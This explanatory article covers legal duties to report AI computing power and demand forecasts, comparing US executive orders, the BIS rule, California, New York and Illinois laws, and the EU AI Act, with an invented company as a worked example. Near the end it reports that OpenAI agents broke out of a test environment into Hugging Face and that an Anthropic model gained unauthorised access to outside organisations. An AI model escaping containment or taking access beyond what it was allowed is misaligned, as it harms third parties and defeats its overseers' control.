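# Reporting obligations for computing power use and demand forecasts in national AI legislation

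## What computing power is and what a report on it contains

Compute reporting obligations are legal duties to tell a public authority, or the public, how much computing power a company owns, uses or expects to need for artificial intelligence. They fall on companies that develop AI models, cloud providers that rent out computers, and data centre operators. Governments want these figures mainly to get early warning of more capable AI systems, to oversee how AI companies divide their computing power between research, safety work and customers, and to plan electricity supply and national computing capacity. Most of the duties aimed at AI developers are still only proposed in bills, but the European Union has one in force, and the United States had one from 2023 to 2025.

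### Operations, chips and electricity

Computing power, or compute for short, is the calculation that chips perform. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. AI models need enormous numbers of these operations, and laws write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^25 means a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The total measures the amount of work done, while operations per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast a machine can do it.

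Both measures appear in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and to any group of linked machines with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A group running at that maximum would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real machines fall well short of their theoretical maximum, so a real run would take longer.

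An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers to fit a body of data. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) explains that training takes a great deal of computing, and usually a great deal of energy, because a language model's performance depends strongly on how many parameters it has, and more parameters require more data. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or inside the company. It continues after training ends, for as long as anyone uses the model, so a law that covers only training compute leaves out all the computing used for inference.

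Training a large model takes thousands of chips working on one task. A computing cluster is a set of chips connected by a network fast enough for them to work together in this way. Under the 2023 order, machines counted as a cluster only if they were in a single data centre, had connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and reached the theoretical maximum just mentioned. Chips in two separate buildings did not count as one cluster, however fast the connection between them.

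Reports often use electricity as a proxy for operations because it is already metered. A data centre operator that lets space to other companies can read the meter without knowing what their chips calculate, and engineers need figures in megawatts to plan power stations and cables. Like computing, electricity can be measured as a rate, in megawatts, or as a total, in megawatt-hours. Installed IT power demand is the power that a data centre's computing equipment can draw by design, so it measures capacity rather than how hard the equipment works. Data centres use enough electricity to interest energy ministries. In *Energy and resource efficiency*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres accounted for up to 1.5% of world electricity demand in 2024, and a forecast that their demand will double by 2030.

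Converting between computation and energy use is imprecise. Different chips use different amounts of power for the same computation (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*). Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by Better Regulation (2024), allows a developer that does not know a model's energy consumption to base the figure on the computing resources used. Estimating computation from energy use is much harder, because a building's meter also records electricity used for cooling and for work unrelated to AI.

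### What a law can require, and who has the figures

Capacity is the simplest thing to report, because it changes only when a company buys, builds or sells. The 2023 order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, all of which the owner already knows.

The amount of computing power a company uses can differ from the amount it owns, because it may leave a cluster half idle, or own no hardware and rent it. The developer has the best figure for a training run, so Annex XI of the AI Act requires the developer to record the computing resources used for training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. But a developer that pays to query another company's closed model often cannot tell how much computing power each answer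 took. Casper and colleagues would let it estimate the amount from context and market prices, provided that it documents the estimate. They propose an itemised report with an entry for each activity, from data preparation to testing. Each entry would describe the activity and its purpose, explain any reliance on freely available resources, justify any estimate or exemption, and show the calculation as well as the result.

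An allocation report shows how a company's total computing power use is split between purposes. Only the company that directs the work can write one, because a chip performs the same kinds of operation whichever department is using it. A Californian bill of December 2026, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would make such reports compulsory. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists the bill's categories as risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers.

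Cloud providers know who rents their machines, which chips they rent and for how long, but they know much less about what customers do with them. The 2023 order still directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The reports would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

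The remaining figures concern the future. A developer can report the training runs it plans, which the 2023 order covered along with those under way. A demand forecast is a broader statement of the chips, operations or megawatts that a company expects to need by a given date. Developers know their own plans, data centre operators know what they intend to build, and electricity networks hold the resulting connection requests. Their figures can differ, for example because a developer may negotiate with several sites for one project, and each site's operator may then request the same megawatts from its own network.

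### Thresholds and reports

Many laws mention computing power without requiring anyone to report it. They set a compute threshold, an amount above which a legal duty applies, but the duty may concern something else. Thresholds appeal to legislators because computing power tends to rise with a model's capabilities, a developer can measure it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a law of this type. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, and sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). It has been in force since 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and send risk assessments to the state's Office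 of Emergency Services, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They do not have to state how much computing power they used. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In Congress, the text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan as *The Frontier Act* (2026) also defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations.

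A threshold forces a company to count its computing power, at least roughly, to learn whether the law applies to it, but the company can then keep the count to itself. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions with an eye to ones that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*).

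An invented company, Halden AI, illustrates the difference between computing capacity and computing use. Halden owns 100,000 chips in one building, each with a maximum of 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so its cluster has a capacity of 2 × 10^20 operations per second. The installed IT power demand is 150 megawatts. Halden trains a model for 60 days with the chips averaging 40% of their maximum, which uses about 4 × 10^26 operations.

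Halden's 4 × 10^26 operations exceed the threshold in SB 53. If its revenue also makes it a large developer, it must publish its framework and file its risk assessments, but neither has to state how much computing power it used. A rival that had used a hundred times as much would have the same duties, and a California official could not tell the two apart from the threshold alone.

If Halden also offers the model in Europe, the AI Act applies both kinds of rule to it. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and Halden's took forty times that. Annex XI then requires Halden to document the 4 × 10^26 operations, the 60 days of training and the energy used, which could be up to 216,000 megawatt-hours for the computing equipment alone. The American order of 2023 would have required Halden to report the cluster's capacity,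 2 × 10^20 operations per second, and its location. SB 27 would add a monthly breakdown, perhaps 60% for research and development, 35% for customers and 5% for risk mitigation.

A government can also decide which AI models to cover without measuring computing power. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary scheme in which classified tests of a model's hacking ability determine whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute threshold and requires no compute report.

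### The choices that distinguish one duty from another

Once legislators decide to require figures, they face nine further choices, and two laws that sound alike can differ on most of them.

- Who reports. The duty can fall on the developer, the owner of the chips, the cloud provider or the data centre operator, and each can supply only what it knows.
- What triggers the duty. SB 27 combines money and computing: it would apply to a developer that spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors. Casper and colleagues prefer separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough, because a developer can lower one by raising the other. Machine-written training data, for instance,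 is cheap but takes much computing, and human-written data is the reverse.
- The unit. Operations, chips, megawatts and percentages are all possible. SB 27 counts operations but would let each developer choose how to measure them, and Lifland and colleagues expect developers to pick whichever method flatters them.
- How often. SB 27 would require monthly reports. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to carry out the 2023 order, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have required them quarterly, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.
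- How far ahead. Under a federal bill on large data centres that the law firm King & Spalding describes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a new facility would submit estimates of its electricity use at least 180 days before it opened. The Commerce Department's rule looked six months ahead.
- To whom. A national security agency, an energy department and a state emergency office will read the same number for different purposes.
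- Whether anyone publishes it. The data centre bill would oblige the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency to post the figures every year. Publication lets outsiders check them, and it also shows competitors and foreign governments what a company has.
- Who checks it. SB 27 provides for independent verification, but only from October 2028, eighteen months after its limits on research computing would start.
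- The penalty. The data centre bill has fines of up to $50,000 a day for negligent failures to report and $100,000 a day for knowing ones. SB 27 would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of worldwide revenue, still unspecified, if that is greater.

### The main laws and bills

California enacted seven data centre laws in September 2026 that will require operators to disclose their electricity and water use, as Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Калифорния обязала дата-центры раскрыть энергопотребление и расход воды*, on the Russian technology site iXBT. H.R. 8094, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to write disclosure rules for large models. Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* lists training on more than 10^26 operations as one of several triggers. The required disclosures appear to include the computing power used to train and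 run the model, which the law firm Alston & Bird lists in its summary. The bill went to a House committee in March 2026, according to ConductAtlas. AGORA, a database of AI laws, marks the 2023 executive order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

California may soon lower the threshold in SB 53. A second bill of December 2026, AB 1, would set it at 10^25 operations, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB*.

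| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Role of computing power | Past or future use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Defunct | Threshold and report | Both |
| US Commerce Department rule (2024) | Proposed under the now defunct order | Threshold and report | Both |
| EU AI Act | In force | Threshold and training record | Past, in the training record |
| California SB 53 | In force | Threshold only | Neither |
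| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | In force, voluntary scheme | None | Neither |
| California data centre laws | Signed September 2026 | Report of electricity use | Past |
| US H.R. 8094 | In House committee | Threshold (one of several triggers) and disclosure | Past |
| US data centre bill | Proposed | Report of electricity use | Both |
| California SB 27 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Threshold and allocation report | Past |

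## The case for early warning, and the United States rule of 2023 to 2025

The early-warning argument for compute reports is that they let a government find out about a powerful AI model before it exists. Training one takes thousands of scarce chips, a building to house them, and as much electricity as a town uses, all of which a company has to arrange well in advance. Officials who know where the large clusters are and which companies plan to train on them have time to prepare. The United States adopted a reporting scheme based on this argument in October 2023 and abandoned the scheme in January 2025.

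### Why hardware gives advance notice

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is one of the fullest statements of the argument. Its nineteen authors included employees of OpenAI, which would itself have to report, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of the methods behind today's AI. The paper starts from the data, algorithms and computing power that go into a model. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost, often without the owner noticing. Chips, however, are physical goods, so each can be in only one data centre at a time.

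Sastry and colleagues see four advantages in regulating AI through computing power. Large clusters are detectable because tens of thousands of chips need space, power and cooling. Chips are excludable, so a seller or a government can keep them from a particular user. Computing power is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up what each one can do. The supply chain is concentrated because very few companies can design or manufacture the most advanced chips. A government that only wants early warning needs to detect clusters and count chips, while excludability matters more if it wants to stop particular users.

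Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, compare training compute with other ways of identifying models that deserve official attention, such as risk estimates, capability tests, and counts of parameters or data. Much of the advantage they find in compute comes from timing, because a developer has to budget computing power before training starts but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. They recommend compute as an initial filter, with models that cross the threshold prompting a notification and a closer look. Tests would then help determine what safeguards the model needs. They do not think compute alone should determine those safeguards, because it is an imperfect proxy for risk.

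Supporters want companies to notify the government before training a model, rather than only before releasing it, because problems can arise in between. A finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy and keep permanently, so checking the company's security is most useful before the files exist. The company's own staff may use the model for months before customers see it. Government experts also need time to design tests for whether the model helps with biological weapons or hacking.

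The case for early warning assumes that dangerous models need a lot of hardware, which is itself disputed. It also assumes that companies settle their plans early enough to report them, and that officials can act on the information.

### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", and from anyone with a large computing cluster.

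The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards that keep users away from these abilities.

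Developers had to report:

- any training under way or planned, and the physical and cyber security around it;
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued its own testing guidelines, the red-teaming results had to include those from any tests of whether the model could make biological weapons easier to develop, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

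A definition based on dangerous abilities gives no warning by itself, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The order therefore set technical conditions that would apply until the Secretary consulted the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence and wrote others. These included thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure.

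The hardware argument applies poorly to the biological threshold. If the invented company Halden AI ran a hundred of its chips at 40% of their maximum, it would reach 10^23 operations in about two weeks. The chips would fit into a few cabinets, so a search for large data centres would miss them. The government had to rely on developers to report these models.

A developer's training compute determined whether it had to report, but the three items above did not include a count of operations. The order itself required a compute figure only from cluster owners, who had to report their capacity. Section 4.2(a) did not let the Secretary delay or forbid a training run, so officials concerned by a report would have needed some other power to act on it.

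### A defence statute as the legal basis

The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 instead of waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. The Act lets the President prepare American industry to supply the national defence. For that purpose, the President can require reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of the industrial base's capabilities. The President had delegated these powers to the Commerce Department, which passed them to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that also runs export controls.

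BIS then had to explain why large AI models were a matter of defence supply, and did so in the notice of its proposed rule, published on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). BIS points out that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI models. The government therefore needs to know how many American companies are developing the most capable models, plan to do so, or own the necessary hardware, in case it has to stimulate development. It also needs test results to judge whether the defence industry can rely on a model, and security details to judge whether an enemy could disable or manipulate it. BIS adds that the government must prepare for foreign adversaries and non-state groups who use such models to develop weapons, which is the reason closest to early warning as Sastry and colleagues meant it.

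The agency's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), likewise describes the purpose as assessing "defense-relevant capabilities". That is broader than warning of danger, since the same report could be useful both to officials who want more military AI and to those who fear it.

The statute also forbids officials to publish what companies submit unless the President finds that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. Companies could therefore report sensitive plans with some assurance of confidentiality, but outsiders could not check whether the government was using the reports at all.

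### The rule that BIS proposed

BIS sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The rule it proposed in September would have required companies to report regularly.

On 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, a company would email BIS about any "applicable activity" that it was carrying out or planned within six months. The term covered a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above the threshold. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to supply anything missing from its filing and seven to clarify an answer. After reporting an activity, a company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

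Companies would provide most of the information in their answers to BIS's questions. The rule required those questions to cover the same three topics that the order set out for developers, plus anything else bearing on safety, reliability or national security. The listed topics centre on models and do not include the location or capacity of clusters, although the rule let BIS ask about other matters. BIS would presumably have asked for this information, because the order still required BIS to collect it, but the text of the rule did not itself require a company to state how much computing power its cluster had.

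BIS also changed the definition of a cluster by dropping the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre and raising the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Suppose that Halden split some of its chips between two sites, each with a maximum of 8 × 10^19 operations per second. Neither site would count under the order. Under the rule they could count together, at 1.6 × 10^20, if the connection between them were fast enough. But the rule refers to "data center networking", so a long-distance link might not qualify. The higher minimum speed narrowed the definition, excluding clusters with links of 200 gigabits per second that the order had covered.

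Two technical clarifications could greatly change a company's total. The rule counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a company that had counted the pair as one would have to double its total. It also excluded "sparsity", a shortcut in which chips skip some multiplications by zero. Manufacturers sometimes advertise a maximum speed that assumes this shortcut and is twice the ordinary one.

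### How much warning a quarterly report would give

Suppose Halden uses half of its building, 50,000 chips with a combined maximum of exactly 10^20 operations per second. At 40% of that maximum, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The rule applied only to clusters above 10^20 operations per second and runs above 10^26 operations, so both would have to be slightly larger for Halden to report them.

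If Halden decided in March to start training on 1 June, it would notify BIS on 15 April, nearly seven weeks before the run started and eleven weeks before it ended. The rule set no deadline for BIS to send its questions. If BIS sent them the same day, the answers would be due on 15 May, in time for officials to consider Halden's security before training began. If BIS took three weeks, the answers would be due in early June, after the run had started.

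Now suppose Halden decides on 20 April to start on 1 May. The run is over by the end of May, but the next notification date is 15 July, so BIS learns of the model nearly seven weeks after Halden has finished training it. At the other extreme, a company that knew on 15 April of a run planned for 15 October would give six months' notice.

A 29-day run can easily start and finish between two reporting dates. Larger clusters make this problem worse because they shorten runs, and Halden would need only two weeks if it used its whole building. A duty to notify BIS before each run, whatever the date, would have closed this gap. BIS did invite comments on how often companies should report.

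The duty to report clusters partly makes up for the weakness. A company can decide to start a training run at a few days' notice, but it cannot acquire 50,000 chips that quickly. BIS would normally have known about the cluster long before any surprise run on it, so it would have known which companies could train a model above the threshold, though not always which were about to.

The six-month duty required companies to disclose particular runs and clusters they planned, but not to estimate how much computing power they would need in total. A company planning ten runs of 9 × 10^25 operations each would report none of them, even though together they add up to nine times the threshold. It would not have to forecast its inference compute either. If serving customers required a new cluster, it would report only the cluster. Six months is also too little notice for planning a power station.

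### What the government collected, and how the rule ended

The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that BIS received initial responses to its January 2024 survey from major AI developers and compute providers. The Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential, so their contents are unknown.

The reports probably concerned plans and hardware more than finished models. In September 2024 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that the threshold for models lay above all or virtually all models then in use. A warning system needs a threshold that high, since one below existing models would have produced reports mostly about products already on sale. But because the threshold was so high, the scheme ended before many models had crossed it.

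The Bureau of Industry and Security took comments on the rule until 11 October 2024, and the AGORA database still listed it as a proposal in mid-November. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. No final rule appears to have followed, and the quarterly reporting cycle never began. Congress doesn't have to vote to start or end a scheme that rests on a presidential order under an existing statute. A later President could use the same powers, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

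The record therefore shows that the government could get major developers to answer questions within months of deciding to ask, but not whether officials learned anything they would otherwise have missed or did anything differently as a result.

President Trump has since returned to the idea of advance notice in a voluntary form. His order of June 2026 encourages companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before public release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier outline had proposed 90 days. The order expressly rules out any requirement for a licence or prior approval. Officials can learn more about a model's abilities from using it than from any compute figure, but under this order they get access only after training and only if the company agrees.

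### The state laws of California, New York and Illinois

States have passed their own frontier AI laws since the federal scheme ended. The AEI comparison covers California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws that followed it. All three use 10^26 operations only as a threshold and do not require developers to report a compute figure.

The California legislature had early warning in mind. In its findings in SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, it described a need to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research and alert policymakers and the public". It chose to do this through documents about risk. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has started to train a model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.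 A company can come under the law before its model is finished, but it does not have to tell the state that it has started training.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it offers a new frontier model to others. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but no developer has to include training compute.

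California can learn of a model earlier than that if the company is already using it internally. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the summaries could serve as a warning before release, and they depend on the developer having assessed the risk.

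New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 aligned it with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

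New York adds a registration duty. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Readers can infer from the list that each company has crossed 10^26 operations or intends to, but not by how much.

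Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. It uses the 10^26 threshold (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

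The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed text, requires an annually renewable disclosure statement much like New York's. It also gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need. An auditor might see how much computing power a company used for training, for example to confirm that the law applies to a model. The audit report does not have to include that figure, and the company can redact trade secrets before sending the report to the state.

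The differences in timing are easiest to see with a single model. Suppose Halden trains its model in June, as in the first example, releases it on 1 October, and earns enough to count as a large developer. The table treats all five schemes as if they were in force at the time.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Compute figure for the authority | First notice of Halden's model |
|---|---|---|---|
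| Executive Order 14110 with the BIS rule | Order defunct, rule never final | Capacity of large clusters | 15 April, before training |
| California SB 53 | In force | None | A summary of risks from internal use, if there is one; otherwise release on 1 October |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | None | As in California |
| Illinois law | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | None | As in California |
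| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | None | About 1 September, if Halden takes part |

The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples. A framework describes how a company manages risk across all its frontier models, so it does not have to reveal that a particular training run is about to begin.

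New York could require compute reports without a new law. The RAISE Act allows its new office to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, although training compute is not among the examples it gives. California's Department of Technology has a narrower task. It must review SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, partly with the aim of letting companies determine before training whether the law will apply to them. An earlier determination would help companies, but it would help the state only if companies had to report it, which would require the legislature to amend the law. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

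## How the EU AI Act makes developers record and notify computing power

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed two duties concerning computing power. Most developers of general-purpose AI models must record how much computing power and energy each model took in a technical file, and the regulator can demand to see that file. Developers must also notify the European Commission, often before training starts, of any model whose training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

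The Act calls these developers "providers" and covers companies anywhere in the world that offer models in the EU. The Commission's AI Office supervises them. The Act does not specify how much computing makes a model general-purpose, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines give an indicative figure of 10^23 operations for models that can generate text, speech, images or video.

### When a developer must notify the Commission

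*Article 51* creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if benchmarks and other technical tools show "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent. The Article also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. This total includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate training data. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, as *General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Models* summarises.

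The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must include "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". A developer whose model falls under the presumption must therefore include a figure for training compute, which the American order of 2023 did not require.

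When a developer must notify the Commission depends on when it knows that it will cross the threshold. Developers can usually tell in advance because training takes considerable planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources", according to the Act's text as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Under the July 2025 guidelines, a developer should estimate the total compute before it starts the main training run, and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. An annex gives methods for estimating compute from the hardware or from the model's design.

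Suppose Halden AI, the invented company, plans a 60-day run on its 100,000 chips. On 2 March 2027, management approves the run and reserves the chips, and training starts on 1 June. If the chips average 40% of their maximum speed, the run passes 10^25 operations after about 35 hours.

| When Halden knows that it will cross the threshold | Date | Notice due by |
|---|---|---|
| When management approves the run and reserves the chips | 2 March | 16 March, 11 weeks before training |
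| When staff estimate the total just before the start | 31 May | 14 June, two weeks into training |
| When the run actually passes 10^25 operations | 2 June | 16 June |

The wording of Article 52 favours the earliest date. Once Halden has reserved 100,000 chips for 60 days, it can hardly deny knowing that it will exceed the threshold. A developer that planned to use 9 × 10^24 operations could more plausibly learn late that it would exceed the threshold, for example if it decided to extend the run. Even the last date in the table is six weeks before Halden's training ends.

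The European deadline brings earlier notice of hurried runs than the quarterly dates in the American proposal would have. If Halden decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 May, Article 52 would require notice by 4 May, while the American proposal would have required it by 15 July.

As a forecast, the notice is limited because, like the American proposal, it does not cover a company's total demand for chips or its plans for inference. A developer that does not intend to offer a model in Europe probably does not have to notify the Commission, because the Act generally requires some connection to the EU. Article 52 also does not let the Commission delay a training run after receiving the notice.

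A developer can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model this way without receiving a notice, and it must publish a list of all models in this class. The Article does not require the list to include each model's training compute.

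### What the technical file contains and who can see it

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers to write technical documentation for the model, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office and national competent authorities on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include at least the computing resources and time used for training, the model's known or estimated energy consumption and, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, "other relevant details related to the training".

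Unlike the notification duty, this duty has no threshold at 10^25 operations. Halden would have to keep the record even for a general-purpose model trained with a tenth as many operations. Article 53 exempts models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, architecture and usage information, unless they carry systemic risk. According to the European Commission (2025), the rules will apply only from 2 August 2027 to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

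Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its transparency chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, covers the parts of Annex XI that apply to every provider. Developers who don't follow the Code must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already contained a documentation form with sections on computational resources and energy consumption. Signatories would complete the form by the time they placed a model on the market, which is usually months after the Article 52 notice.

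The final form specifies the figures that the Annex describes only in general terms. A developer enters the training time, the number of operations and the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, and explains how it measured or estimated the last two. The AI Office sees the number of operations to two significant figures, while national authorities see only the order of magnitude. Halden would enter about 4.1 × 10^26 operations for the AI Office and 10^26 for a national authority. Signatories keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release.

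The form also has a field for the number of operations the model needs for a standard inference task, such as generating a given amount of text. This figure helps to compare the efficiency of two models, but it does not show how much computing a company uses to serve its customers, which also depends on how many requests they make.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model | Public |
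|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a model above 10^25 operations | Receives it automatically | No right to it under Article 52 | No | Only the list of models |
| Training compute and training time | On request | On request, less precisely under the Code | No | No |
| Energy consumption | On request | On request | No | No |

Companies that build products on a model receive separate documents under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, which does not expressly include energy or training compute. Officials who obtain the technical file must not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information in it. The public can read a summary of the training content but not the computing record.

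### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers to demand information and access to models, to order developers to reduce risks, and to have a model withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The AI Office still prefers to start with informal discussions of a developer's practices, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

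The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, infers from these requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies to have drafted their documentation and checked whether their models carry systemic risk. Developers of models in the systemic-risk class received additional questions, and the Article 52 notices presumably helped the office decide whom to ask.

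More than 30 developers received requests, which the Commission confirmed on 1 September. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright and transparency (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the same number and similar subjects. Neither account mentions training compute or energy, although a request for the technical file would cover both.

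The most prominent requests followed security incidents. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient, and that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring.

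Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). An Article 52 notice would not have prevented that, because it does not cover how a model behaves in tests. Officials learn from the notice that a company is training a large model, which may help them decide whom to watch.

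By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined anyone for an incomplete compute record or a late notice. In October it was still working on procedure. Under its draft rules, each of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

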